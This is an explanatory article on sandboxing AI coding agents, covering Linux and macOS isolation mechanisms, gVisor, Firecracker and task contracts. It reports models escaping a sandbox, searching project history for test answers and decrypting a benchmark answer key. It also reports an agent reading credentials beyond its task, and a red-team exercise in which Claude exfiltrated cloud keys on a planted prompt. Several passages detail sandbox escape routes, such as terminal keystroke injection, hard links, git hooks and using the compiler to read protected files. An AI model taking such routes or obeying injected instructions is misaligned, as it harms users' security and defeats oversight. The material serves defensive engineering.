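# Sandboxing code-executing AI agents: isolation techniques, hardening profiles and work contracts

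## What a sandbox for an AI agent has to contain

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act through tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the developer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". For agents that write software, the most important tool is the one that runs commands on a computer. The model can use it to install packages and run tests, but also to do almost anything else the computer's owner could do, because commands normally run with the owner's permissions.

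A sandbox is an execution environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change, contact or consume. The problem it addresses is older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* used "confinement" to mean letting a borrowed program work on data while ensuring that the program cannot release the data. An agent's code is a borrowed program in this sense, but it is written just before it runs, and usually nobody has read it.

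### From the model's text to a running process

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test. The agent's software, usually called the runtime or harness, assembles a list of messages: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the developer's request. It sends the list to the model, which only returns text. According to a guide from the University of Vermont, the model never touches the machine directly; it requests a tool, and the tool carries out the action. In this example, the returned text includes a tool call in an agreed format, with the command `pytest` (a common program for running Python tests) as its argument. The runtime parses the call, runs the command, adds the output to the list and sends everything back to the model. Pirch and colleagues describe this loop as running until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a maximum number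 of steps.

The command is only text until the runtime runs it. The operating system then starts a process, which is a running program with its own memory and identity. To access a file or a network connection, the process has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls files, memory, processes and devices. It checks whether the process has the privilege (the right) to perform the requested action. By default, a process inherits its privileges from whoever started it, so `pytest` can read every file that the developer can read. On most developers' machines, those files include credentials, which are the passwords, keys and login tokens that prove someone's identity to other services.

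`pytest` loads the project's test files and executes whatever Python they contain. That Python may start a shell, the shell may start a downloader, and each new process inherits the same privileges.

Many agent products place a filter in front of the command tool. Lecture slides from UT Austin show a typical set of rules, which lets `git status` run without asking, pauses before `git push` and blocks `sudo`, the command for acting as administrator. Such a filter checks the command string before anything runs. In the example the string is `pytest`, which is harmless. If a test file opens the developer's cloud credentials and posts them to a stranger's server, the filter can't detect this from the string, and it can't intervene once the process has started. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* adds that attackers exploit this by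 calling a restricted tool through an approved one. The slides describe patterns that block command strings as "guardrails against accidents", which seems right. A cleverer filter wouldn't help much, because it would have to predict the behaviour of every file the command loads, including files that the command itself writes while running.

A kernel-level limit doesn't have this weakness, since every process in the chain has to make system calls, however it was started. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the documentation for the sandbox in its coding agent Claude Code, similarly distinguishes permission rules, which are applied to the command string before it runs, from the sandbox, which the operating system enforces on the running process and its children, even when an allowed command does more than its name suggests. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the equivalent page for its agent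 Codex, likewise says that Git, package managers and test runners inherit the boundary.

It isn't always obvious whether a limit is enforced or only advisory. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes OpenAI's first prototype, which had both kinds. Windows enforced the limit on writing files. For the network, the team had no administrator rights and so could not install firewall rules. Instead, it set environment variables that pointed web traffic at a dead address, and it placed dummy versions of the remote-login programs where the system would find them before the real ones. This stopped most ordinary tools, but not programs that ignored the variables or opened a connection directly, as many well-meant programs do. Wiesen calls this network limit "advisory". In the redesign, commands run under a separate Windows user account, and a firewall rule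 blocks that account.

An enforced limit depends on whatever enforces it. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. *Sandlock* (2026), a sandbox for agent code on Linux, lists the software in its own: the host's kernel, Sandlock's supervisor program, and the agent runtime that embeds it. It explicitly excludes kernel flaws from its scope, so the guarantee does not hold against an attacker who exploits one. The list rightly omits the model and anything the model runs. Pirch and colleagues go further and treat the model as wholly untrusted, like a computer user whom a fraudster may already have deceived. They found that many open-source assistants in the style of OpenClaw, which run on a user's own machine, keep tool execution, memory and file access in a single zone of trust, where the code that does the checking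 is no better protected than the code it checks.

### Who or what causes the harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers.

User misuse includes both malice and carelessness. A user may ask the agent to bypass a check they find annoying, or to run a destructive command they don't understand.

Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic reports that its Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognised a benchmark they were being run on and decrypted its answer key. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* gives a more everyday hypothetical example, in which a session that is supposed to set up a GitHub login reads a file of stored passwords to save the user a step. According to Anthropic, more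 capable models make fewer plain errors but are also better at finding routes that no one thought to forbid.

The external attacker mostly works through prompt injection, planting instructions in content that the agent will read. In Apache Magpie's example, an emailed vulnerability report includes a polite request to paste in the contents of the cloud credentials file "for context". NVIDIA lists other places where such text can hide, including code repositories, proposed code changes, the instruction files that agents load at startup, and responses from tool servers. The external attacker can also use conventional attacks on the runtime.

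Real cases can fall into more than one category. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee by email to launch Claude Code with a ready-made prompt. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. Someone other than the user wrote the instruction, the user entered it and the model obeyed. A detector of suspicious text had nothing to catch because the request came from the user. A sandbox that denied the agent access to the credentials file or blocked the outgoing message would have stopped the theft, regardless of who was at fault.

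This is the main reason for putting the hard limit in the environment and not in the model or the user. The alternatives help, but they fail at a measurable rate. By Anthropic's own figures, users approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw, and a classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions catches about 83% of overeager ones before they run. On a prompt injection benchmark by the testing firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. These last results are the most worrying, because an attacker who can plant text in a public repository can usually try again.

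A sandbox protects less well against the user than against the agent or an outsider, because the user can often reconfigure it, while the other two have to break it. According to Anthropic's documentation, an organisation can fix many settings centrally, but a developer can always add to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. A sandbox also does not prevent damage within the access it grants, whatever the cause, so an agent with permission to edit a project folder can still ruin the files in it.

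Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished three kinds of damage: unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and unauthorised denial of use. An agent can cause all three, for example by leaking a key, tampering with a startup script, or starting a runaway process that uses up the machine's memory. Discussions of agents concentrate on the first two. *Sandlock*, for instance, leaves deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's shared resources outside its threat model.

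### Least privilege, denial by default and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder observed that security aims to prevent *all* unauthorised use, and that proving a system achieves this would require showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat. No method of building a flawless system existed (and none does now, at least for general-purpose systems), so they offered eight design principles, which they described as warnings more than absolute rules. Three of these recur in nearly everything written since about confining agents.

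Least privilege is the principle that a program should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This is difficult to apply to an agent because one request contains several jobs. Installing a project's packages requires network access and permission to write to the package folder, but running the tests afterwards requires neither. *Sandlock* therefore argues for splitting a task into stages with different limits, so that the stage that handles untrusted content has no network access and the stage with network access never sees that content. A malicious test file that reads private data then can't send it over the network.

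Denial by default means that a system refuses any access its rules don't explicitly allow. The 1975 paper calls this principle "fail-safe defaults" and credits it to E. Glaser in 1965. It makes omissions easier to catch, because somebody soon complains when a missing permission blocks a legitimate action, whereas a missing prohibition lets a harmful action succeed and perhaps nobody ever notices. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents in hardened environments, applies the principle to the network. A proxy (a relay for outgoing traffic) refuses every internet domain outside a fixed list of 205, and a firewall rule rejects traffic that tries to bypass the proxy, including traffic from child processes.

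Claude Code's sandbox follows the principle for writing but not for reading. According to Anthropic's documentation, it blocks writes outside the working folder by default but allows reads from nearly the whole computer, including credential files, until someone adds those files to a deny list. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless an administrator has configured it to stop instead. These defaults are reasonable for a tool that has to work on any user's laptop, but poor for an unattended agent, because nobody is there to read the warning.

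Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. The design in *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) applies this rule even to the files in an agent's own workspace. The agent's process cannot open them directly and has to go through a broker, a separate trusted program that checks and records each read and write. The paper acknowledges that direct reads would be faster, but rejects them because reads of sensitive files in particular have to be checked against the policy.

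Saltzer and Schroeder were also suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. An agent's "always allow" button does the same thing. NVIDIA recommends never storing an approval, because if a user allows the agent to edit a shell startup file for a good reason, the stored approval also covers the next edit, which an attacker may write.

Incomplete mediation is easy to miss when a sandbox reliably blocks the attacks it does cover. Pirch and colleagues tried sixteen attacks on four assistants, counting an attack as successful if it worked within three trials. Five of the attacks targeted things that a sandbox should protect, such as stored credentials and the agent's own code. All five succeeded against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, and none succeeded against Nanobot with its sandbox switched on. IronClaw and NemoClaw each failed to stop one,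 which the study attributes to minor mistakes. Yet seven of the other attacks succeeded against Nanobot through routes that its sandbox did not cover, including one that fetched arbitrary web addresses and one that extracted another user's data. The sample is small and the study mostly kept the recommended default settings, so the results are limited evidence of what an expert could achieve with the same software.

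### Mechanism, profile and contract

People use "sandbox" for several things, including mechanisms and profiles. A mechanism is a technique that enforces a limit, such as a filter on system calls or a virtual machine. A profile is a choice of settings for one or more mechanisms. For example, the agent described in xAI's *Sandbox* relies on two operating system features, Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, and offers named profiles on top of them, with `off` as the default. Under `workspace`, the agent can read every file on the machine and its child processes can use the network. Under `strict`, it can read only the current folder and system paths, and its child processes have no network access. The same code enforces both profiles, so a statement that an agent "runs under Landlock" is not very informative unless the profile is also known.

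A reference hardening profile is a profile published in a form that others can test. A restricted-worker profile is a reference hardening profile for a worker, the untrusted agent process that carries out a single assigned task. It grants few privileges and no standing credentials, and it gives the worker one fixed way to return results to a controller, the trusted software that started the worker. The term "restricted-worker profile" is descriptive. No standard defines it, and there seems to be no published profile of that name. The nearest namesake is in Chromium (2011), the open-source project behind Google Chrome. Its macOS sandbox file for the process that runs web workers (background scripts belonging to a web page) has a comment describing it as "the most restrictive sandbox profile".

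A profile applies to every task that runs under it, so it cannot express what a particular task is for. A contract does this with a machine-readable statement of one task's inputs, permitted effects, limits, outputs and acceptance conditions. The idea is already in use under various names. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* separates an agent's sandbox defaults from a "Manifest", which it calls the workspace contract and which covers, among other things, the files and repositories in a fresh session. A page from the conference organiser AI Engineer describes a sandbox contract for a generated program that summarises a table of data. The contract names the only input the program may read, limits its execution, allows no network destinations and names the only result that may leave the sandbox.

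Suppose that program runs under xAI's `strict` profile, reads the right table, contacts nobody, and writes its summary into the current folder, along with a script it wasn't asked to write. The profile permits all of this. Only the contract gives the controller grounds to refuse the script, or to reject the summary if its totals don't match the table.

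## Restricting a process that shares the host's kernel

Sandbox tools on Linux combine several of the kernel's restrictions, because the kernel has no single setting that sandboxes a process. Developers added these restrictions at different times and for different purposes. Each covers a different aspect of what a process does, so a profile that omits one usually leaves a gap in that area.

### The Linux mechanisms

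A namespace gives a group of processes its own copy of something that the rest of the machine shares. A process in its own mount namespace has its own tree of files. A separate network namespace gives it its own network interfaces, and a separate PID namespace prevents it from seeing or signaling processes outside. Other types cover the machine's name, communication between processes, user accounts and the view of control groups. The kernel looks up a requested name in the process's own copy rather than checking the request against a list of rules, so the process can't reach what isn't there. Child processes start in their parent's namespaces. The limits are coarse. The main choices for a folder are to leave it out of the tree, include it, or include it as read-only.

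Creating any type of namespace except a user namespace requires administrator rights. Inside a user namespace, an ordinary user can appear to be the administrator. According to the official documentation for *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), a mechanism described below, any process can normally create a user namespace and then holds every privilege within it, including those needed to create the other types. A developer can therefore build a sandbox on a laptop without an administrator's help. However, user namespaces also let untrusted code use parts of the kernel that ordinary programs never reach, so a careful profile stops code inside the sandbox from creating more of them.

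The kernel uses control groups to limit the total memory, processor time and number of processes that a group of processes can use. When a group exceeds its memory limit, the kernel kills a process in it, and when it reaches its process limit, attempts to start another process fail. Child processes join their parent's group, so a program can't get around the limits by splitting itself into several processes. Control groups are the usual defence against a runaway process that uses up the machine's memory, but they can't restrict which files a process reads or which machines it contacts.

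Linux once had only ordinary users and the administrator, `root`, who could do anything. Capabilities divide root's power into separate rights, such as one for mounting file systems and one for reading any file regardless of its owner. When a process attempts a privileged operation, the kernel checks whether it holds the matching capability and refuses if it doesn't. A child process starts with its parent's capabilities. Dropping every capability is easy and sensible, but it doesn't protect the credentials in a developer's home folder, because code that runs as the developer can read them without any capability.

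A process can also regain a capability it has dropped. Some programs, including `sudo`, carry a "setuid" mark that makes them run with their owner's rights, whoever starts them. If a process sets the `no_new_privs` flag on itself, the kernel ignores these marks when the process starts a new program. Child processes inherit the flag, and nothing can clear it. The flag only blocks rights gained by starting a program, so a process keeps any rights it already has. As Salaün points out, the flag also doesn't stop a process from gaining capabilities by creating a new user namespace.

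Seccomp filters system calls. A process installs a small filter program, and from then on the kernel runs it at every system call, passing it the call's number and arguments. The filter can allow the call, make it fail or kill the process. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that filtering is useful because every process has access to many system calls that it never uses, and people keep finding bugs in system calls. A filter reduces the kernel code that an attacker can reach.

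Alhindi and Hallett (2024), in *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, confirm that child processes inherit seccomp filters and explain the mechanism's main limit. A filter can restrict writing to one particular open file because the number that identifies the file is passed directly as an argument. It can't check the path in a request to open a file because that argument is a pointer to the path's location in memory, and filters can't follow pointers. This restriction is deliberate, since another thread of the same process could replace the path after the filter checked it and before the kernel used it. Seccomp can therefore stop a program from opening any files, but not from opening a specific one such as `credentials`. The Linux kernel documentation states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox."

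Landlock covers much of what seccomp can't express. To restrict itself, a process first declares which kinds of action to control, such as reading, writing or deleting files. It then adds rules, each naming a folder and the actions allowed on everything beneath it. The kernel denies any declared action that no rule allows, but doesn't restrict undeclared ones. When the process later opens a file, the kernel looks for a rule on the file or a folder above it, and if there is none, the call fails with a "permission denied" error. Child processes inherit the restriction, and no process can remove it. A process can stack up to 16 layers of rules, and an action succeeds only if every layer allows it.

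Salaün acknowledges several gaps in Landlock. A process can still use files that were already open when the restriction took effect. Landlock can't yet control some operations, including `stat`, which returns a file's size and dates, and `chmod`, which changes its permissions. Its network rules are based on port numbers, so they can allow web traffic in general but can't limit it to specific websites.

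Landlock has also gained restrictions in stages, so older kernels lack the newer ones. Salaün recommends applying whatever the running kernel supports, and the example program in the documentation continues unrestricted if Landlock is missing. That makes sense for a document viewer that uses Landlock as an extra precaution, but an agent whose file limits depend on Landlock should not start without it.

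Use of Landlock is recent. Alhindi and Hallett searched the packages of Debian and Fedora, two major Linux distributions, between April and August 2023. Fewer than 1% called a sandboxing mechanism directly. About four in five of the packages that used seccomp checked arguments as well as system call numbers. Landlock appeared only in kernel packages, as test code and a sample program. By 2026, several agent sandboxes relied on Landlock, including xAI's and *Sandlock*.

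### bubblewrap and Seatbelt

Few developers call these mechanisms themselves. On Linux, Claude Code and others use bubblewrap, a small command-line tool that sets up several of them and then starts a program. According to its Arch Linux manual page, *BWRAP(1)*, bubblewrap creates a mount namespace with an empty file tree held in memory. The caller lists the folders to attach to that tree, each writable or read-only. By default, the process keeps no capabilities. bubblewrap also sets `no_new_privs`, according to its own description.

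Everything else is optional. The program keeps the developer's network access unless the caller requests a separate network namespace. bubblewrap applies seccomp filters only if the caller supplies them already compiled. It can also hide the machine's control groups from the program, but this doesn't limit memory or processor time, so the caller needs another tool for that. The project therefore describes bubblewrap as a toolkit without a security policy of its own, and warns that the level of protection is "entirely determined by the arguments".

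A profile that restricts only files and network access can miss an escape route through the terminal. Suppose a sandboxed program has no network and sees only the project folder, but is still attached to the terminal from which the developer started it. On some systems, it can insert keystrokes into that terminal's input, and the developer's shell then runs them as commands outside the sandbox. The manual recommends either giving the program a new terminal session or blocking the relevant operation with seccomp.

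Child processes inherit everything bubblewrap sets up, since they inherit each of the parts. What bubblewrap can't express follows from the parts too.

macOS has a different mechanism, usually known as Seatbelt. A command called `sandbox-exec` starts a program under a written profile, and the kernel checks the program's operations, such as opening a file or a connection, against it. Children run under the same profile. As Apache Magpie explains, the kernel rejects a forbidden file operation before the request reaches the file system. A profile can combine file and network rules, which on Linux takes at least two mechanisms or a recent version of Landlock, but it doesn't limit memory or processor time.

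A Seatbelt profile can allow everything by default and list exceptions, or deny everything by default and list permissions. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) illustrates the case for denial by default. The study gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small neural networks and, in some experiments, a Python session to analyse them with. The first version of the profile allowed access by default and denied it to the project's own repository. While preparing an experiment on distinguishing fine-tuned versions of the Gemma language model, Kundu noticed that a download cache elsewhere in the home folder was still readable and contained the original Gemma model. The revised profile denies access to the network, the entire home folder and the temporary folders, then re-allows a scratch folder and the Python installation. An audit of the earlier transcripts found that Claude's code had not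 accessed the file system, so the mistake apparently did no harm.

Profiles that deny everything by default break network name lookup, databases and connections to container software, according to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions drawn mostly from building one desktop agent program. Developers then have to find out which permissions each tool needs, usually by watching it fail.

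### One attempt to read a credential file

In the earlier `pytest` example, the project is in `/home/dev/project`, and the malicious test file tries to open `/home/dev/.aws/credentials`, which contains the developer's keys to a cloud service.

Under bubblewrap, the caller has attached the system folders read-only and the project folder as writable. To put the project at its usual path, bubblewrap created `/home` and `/home/dev` in memory inside the new tree, and they contain only the project. When the test calls `open` with the path of the credentials, the kernel looks up that path in the process's own tree and finds no `.aws` folder in `/home/dev`. The call fails with "No such file or directory", and the kernel never checks whether the test may read the real file.

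Landlock leaves the machine's ordinary file tree visible to the process, so the same path leads to the real credentials file. The kernel then checks for a Landlock rule that allows reading on the file or any directory above it, such as `.aws` or `/home/dev`. The profile has rules for `/usr` and `/home/dev/project`, but neither directory contains the credentials, so the call fails with "Permission denied". The test can still call `stat`, which reveals the file's existence, size and time of last change.

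Seatbelt resembles Landlock here. Apache Magpie gives the usual message on macOS as "Operation not permitted".

All three keep the keys secret. The mount namespace also hides the fact that the keys exist, but this makes accidental failures harder to diagnose, because a file that the profile hides looks the same as a file that somebody forgot to create.

The result depends on the request coming from inside the sandbox. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it, as Apache Magpie points out. They run in the agent's own runtime, with all the rights of the user who started it. If the model uses the built-in reading tool to request the credentials, bubblewrap and Seatbelt don't apply, and only a separate permission rule blocks the request.

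### The guarantee as four sets

Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, trained an agent that works through shell commands, and they specify the sandbox for those commands unusually precisely. Let P be the process that runs a command, together with all its descendants. Let W be the task's workspace folder, R a fixed list of system paths, and T a time limit. The sandbox is supposed to guarantee that:

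- writes(P) ⊆ W: everything P writes is in the workspace;
- reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ R: everything P reads is in the workspace or on the read-only list;
- net(P) = ∅: the set of P's network connections is empty;
- time(P) ≤ T: P runs for at most T, measured by the clock.

Landlock enforces the first two terms, R and W. Its rules allow reading, listing and executing on each path in R, and on paths in W they also allow writing, creating and removing. To enforce the third term, the launcher starts each command in a new network namespace, which has no connection to the outside. A watchdog, an ordinary program running outside the sandbox, enforces the fourth by killing the command's session after time T. In the experiments, T was 10 seconds per command.

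The launcher first creates the namespaces and disconnects the command's keyboard input. The new process then sets `no_new_privs`, which Landlock requires of any process without administrator rights. It installs the Landlock rules, moves to W and only then starts the shell that runs the agent's command. Because of this order, the untrusted code never runs without the restrictions. Its child processes inherit them, so the guarantee can cover all of P.

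This is a good way to state what a sandbox does because a tester can try to break each term. But Su and Wen's experiments are about training the agent, so confidence in the guarantee has to come from the documented behaviour of the mechanisms. All four terms are slightly too strong compared with Salaün's documentation.

The writing term is the clearest case. Su and Wen's specification lists the actions that Landlock controls but omits truncation, which cuts a file short or empties it. Landlock treats truncation as a separate right and restricts it only if a process declares it. If the code matches the specification, a command that can't write to the developer's files outside W could still empty them. Adding the missing right would fix this on any kernel that supports it. A command could also use `chmod` to make a private file outside W readable by other users of the machine, and no Landlock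 setting would prevent that.

The reading term holds for the contents of files that a command opens, but not for the sizes and dates that `stat` returns.

For the network term, the gap is local sockets. Programs on the same machine can communicate through a socket that appears as a file, and a network namespace doesn't block these sockets because the kernel finds them through the file tree. Some of the programs at the other end are powerful. Joshi gives the example of a key agent, a background program that holds login keys and uses them on request, so code can use a key without reading it. Landlock can restrict connections to such sockets since version 9 of its interface, but Su and Wen's list doesn't include that right. A mount namespace that leaves out the socket's folder would also block access to it.

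A child process could probably outlive the time limit by running in a new session, since the watchdog kills only the original one. A PID namespace would prevent this, because the kernel kills everything in the namespace when its first process ends. The guarantee also doesn't cover memory use or the number of processes. Su and Wen try to prevent fork bombs, programs that endlessly copy themselves, with a filter that rejects commands matching known patterns, and their guarantee applies only to commands that pass it. The filter checks only the command's text, so it can miss a fork bomb inside a script. A control group that limits the number of processes would stop the fork bomb however it started.

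These gaps are small and mostly easy to close. The sandbox was for training runs on prepared files, where little was at stake, but the gaps matter more if someone copies the specification for an agent that works next to a developer's real files.

### Path rules describe names, not files

The first two terms rely on rules about paths, but on Linux and macOS one file can have several equally valid names, known as hard links. If somebody created a hard link inside the project folder to the credentials before the sandbox started, a mount namespace that includes the project also includes the credentials, and Landlock allows reading them because the name in use lies beneath W. Symbolic links are less dangerous because they contain only the text of another path. The kernel follows that path, and the attempt fails as before.

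Joshi describes a similar problem with rules that deny a particular path. A sandboxed command can rename the login file, or a folder above it, to a place where reading is allowed and read it there. Joshi's remedy is to also stop commands from creating, renaming or removing the path and its parents, even if these don't exist yet. The catalogue labels this remedy "Believed", not "Tested", even for the author's own program.

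The renaming attack mostly threatens profiles that allow everything except what is on a list. A process can't rename a file that is absent from its mount namespace. Landlock blocks a process from moving or linking a file into a folder where it would gain rights over that file, but this doesn't protect against hard links that already exist.

Many container systems use an overlay file system, which merges several folders into one view. Salaün warns that a Landlock rule on one of the source folders has no effect on the merged view, even though the same contents appear in both.

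Path rules also don't account for how a file will be used later. A project folder can contain scripts that Git runs automatically, for example before each commit. An agent allowed to write anywhere in the folder can write one of these scripts, which then runs outside the sandbox the next time the developer commits, even though the sandbox enforced its rule correctly. A profile can make those files read-only, but its author has to know about each of them. Some newer designs bind permissions to the file itself, which solves the problem of multiple names but doesn't prevent this kind of escape.

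### The compiler may read it, the agent may not

A rule about files can be insufficient even when every file has exactly one name. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a research group that uses Claude Code on a fluid simulation program. Some of the source files contain unpublished or licensed scientific models. The compiler has to read these files to build the program, but the agent must not, because whatever it reads goes into a transcript that leaves the machine.

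The agent starts the compiler from its own shell, in the same container and under the same user account. Whether the compiler or the agent opens a protected file, the kernel treats the read as a permitted user opening a permitted path. The two reads differ in where the contents go afterwards, which neither Landlock nor a mount namespace takes into account.

Roy listed fifteen routes through which a protected file's contents could reach the agent, and worked out which of four measures would stop each one in the group's actual configuration. The measures were the container, Claude Code's permission rules, its sandbox, and the written instructions the agent reads at the start of a session. The container stopped none of the routes, because the protected files were in the project folder it shared with the agent. The instructions contained the full rule but couldn't enforce it. The permission rules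 and the sandbox both covered two routes, the sandbox alone covered seven, and the permission rules alone covered one, which was the built-in reading tool.

Neither covered the remaining five, in which the agent gets another program to read the file: a build script, a helper script attached to the agent, an external tool server, the version-control system with its stored history, or the compiler, which can print a source file as well as compile it. The compiler is the hardest to deal with because the sandbox must let it read the file for the build to work, and it then has that access whatever the agent asks it to produce.

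These figures come mostly from analysis, not experiment. Roy ran only two of the fifteen routes, against a dummy folder in July 2026, and both were refused on the first attempt. Roy alone chose and classified the routes, for one configuration of one product, so the five uncovered routes can't be used to estimate how often an attack would succeed. The argument about the compiler seems sound, though, and doesn't depend on the count.

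Longer lists of forbidden commands didn't solve the problem. Over five weeks the group's deny list grew from 14 rules to 586. The first three revisions added 118, 13 and 4 new command names. The last revision added no new names, only 30 rules extending old ones to a file that the list should already have covered. The rules also interfered with ordinary work. Of 64 refusals over about seven weeks, 54 blocked a whole line of several commands when only one was objectionable. Only four refusals were classified as protecting a target file, though Roy describes that count as a lower bound.

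With SELinux, a Linux security module, an administrator can put the compiler in a different category from the agent and let only the compiler's category open certain files. An ordinary user can't install such a policy, and in Roy's deployment the kernel belonged to someone else. Even with such a policy in place, the agent could still run the compiler and read its output. This is a "confused deputy" problem, in which a trusted program uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them.

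An ordinary user can move the protected files to a second user account and let the agent request a build from there. A service on that account runs a build script that the agent can't edit and returns a filtered reply. Error messages quote lines of the protected source, so returning them in full leaks some of it, but returning only "passed" or "failed" withholds information that the agent needs to fix its mistakes. Roy's group accepted the leak through error messages and has not closed the compiler route.

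None of this matters for most tasks, because the agent is allowed to read everything the compiler reads. Where it does matter, the secret should stay outside the sandbox, since anything a program inside can read should count as readable by the agent.

### Ordinary containers and the shared kernel

An ordinary container, such as one run by Docker, combines the mechanisms in this section. The container software unpacks an image, a prepared file tree containing a program and the libraries it needs. It gives the program its own namespaces with the image as its file tree, puts it in a control group, removes many of root's capabilities and usually installs a seccomp filter. The agent can then install packages and change system files without affecting the developer's own copies. This convenience is a major reason people run agents in containers.

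A container is about as secure as its settings. It has the same inheritance rules and gaps as the mechanisms it is built from, and any folder the developer shares with it is fully exposed to the code inside, as the fluid simulation group found. A container can also have a control group with no memory limit set.

Code sandboxed with containers, bubblewrap, Landlock or Seatbelt makes its system calls to the same kernel as every other process on the machine, and better settings can't remove this weakness. A namespace changes what a process can see, but when the process opens a file, the kernel runs the same code in the same memory as it does for any other process. If that code has a flaw that lets a caller write to kernel memory, an attacker can change the kernel's records of which capabilities a process holds, which namespaces it is in and which Landlock rules apply to it.

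Combining these mechanisms therefore gives less protection than the number of layers suggests. They work well as a backup for configuration mistakes in one another. For example, Landlock can still block access to a file that someone accidentally exposed in the mount namespace. But they tend to fail together against a kernel flaw. Seccomp is a partial exception because it can make the flawed code unreachable, but it has to allow the system calls that `pytest` and the compiler need, and a flaw may be in one of those. To remove most or all of its dependence on the host's kernel code, a sandbox has to put another layer between the agent's system calls and that kernel, as gVisor and virtual machines do.

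## Giving the agent's code a separate kernel

gVisor and virtual machines give the sandbox a kernel of its own. When `pytest` opens a file, this second kernel answers the system call, and the host's kernel receives only the requests that the second kernel can't handle alone. An attacker who breaks the second kernel controls the sandbox, but still has to cross another boundary to reach the developer's machine.

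How much a separate kernel helps depends on what still reaches the host. Suppose the tests in the earlier example open a legitimate data file, `/home/dev/project/prices.csv`. In an ordinary container, the host's kernel handles the whole operation, from looking up the path to reading the disk.

### gVisor's user-space kernel

gVisor, a Google project, runs container images on a kernel that is itself an ordinary program. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) describes its two parts: the Sentry, which emulates a kernel for the container and handles most of its system calls, and the Gofer, which passes file requests on to the host. The Sentry keeps its own list of processes and table of open files, and it has its own network code.

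When `pytest` calls `open`, the processor switches to the host's kernel, as it does for any system call. gVisor has configured that kernel, for example with a seccomp filter, to pass the call to the Sentry instead of carrying it out. The Sentry copies the path out of `pytest`'s memory, looks it up in its own file tree and checks whether the process may open the file. Since `prices.csv` is in a folder that the developer shared with the sandbox, the Sentry requests it from the Gofer. The Gofer opens the real file with a system call and passes back a handle. The Sentry records the handle and returns a number to `pytest`, which can't easily detect that the reply didn't come from Linux.

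This arrangement avoids seccomp's problem with paths, because the Sentry checks and uses its own copy of the path, which the program can't change. If the malicious test tries to open `/home/dev/.aws/credentials`, the Sentry finds no such file in its tree and doesn't pass the request on.

gVisor can also let the Sentry open files itself, starting from folder handles that it received at start-up. This saves an exchange between two processes each time a program opens a file, but it gives the Sentry more rights on the host.

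The host's kernel still schedules the Sentry, gives it memory and reads data through the open handles. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) measured how many kinds of system call reach the host. It tested five sandbox products in May 2026 on one rented server running Linux 6.8. Over 100 runs of a short script that loads two Python data libraries, the Sentry made 41 different kinds of system call to the host, compared with 62 for the container product.

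That difference looks modest because the numbers cover only the system calls a harmless script needed. Hostile code in the container could have tried any other system call too, because the product had switched off Docker's default seccomp filter. Under gVisor, the Sentry handles hostile code's system calls, and a filter limits the Sentry itself to 84 host system calls, even if an attacker takes it over.

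gVisor's main cost is that the Sentry has to reimplement Linux, and the copy is incomplete. Programs that use `io_uring`, a fast interface for reading and writing files, get an error saying that the function doesn't exist. *Sandlock* names build tools as a particular problem, since some depend on fine details of how system calls behave. A coding agent may therefore see a build fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the code it is working on.

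### Firecracker's virtual machines

A virtual machine runs an unmodified Linux kernel, called the guest kernel, so nobody has to reimplement system calls. The boundary relies on the processor's virtualization support, which provides a guest mode. In this mode, the guest kernel controls its own processes and memory as usual, but the processor translates every memory address through a second table that only the host can change. The guest therefore has no address that leads to the host's memory. KVM, a part of the host's kernel, manages guest mode.

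A virtual machine also needs a disk, a network card and other hardware, and a virtual machine monitor provides virtual versions of these. Amazon Web Services developed Firecracker, a deliberately minimal monitor that runs on the host as an ordinary process, one for each virtual machine. Such small virtual machines are called microVMs.

When `pytest` calls `open` in a Firecracker virtual machine, the processor switches to the guest kernel without leaving guest mode. The guest kernel looks up the path on its own virtual disk. If the relevant parts of the disk are already in its memory, it returns a file descriptor to `pytest` without involving the host.

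If the guest kernel does need the disk, it writes a request into a queue in its memory, such as "read these eight blocks into this address", and signals the disk device. The signal makes the processor leave guest mode, and KVM takes over and notifies Firecracker. Firecracker checks the request, reads the data from a disk image (an ordinary file on the host) and copies it into the guest's memory. It then signals that the data is ready, and the guest kernel finishes opening the file.

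The host sees block numbers but no file paths, so it can't apply a rule such as "deny `.aws/credentials`" or log which files the agent opened. The developer controls access by choosing what to put on the virtual disk. Firecracker can't share a live folder with the guest, so a tool has to copy the project onto the disk or send it through some other channel. The agent can't read the developer's credentials unless somebody copies them in.

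Andronchik and Lokhmakov's measurements fit this description. Firecracker made the same 13 kinds of system call to the host whether the guest ran the data script or only printed a line of text. Its filter allows 55 kinds.

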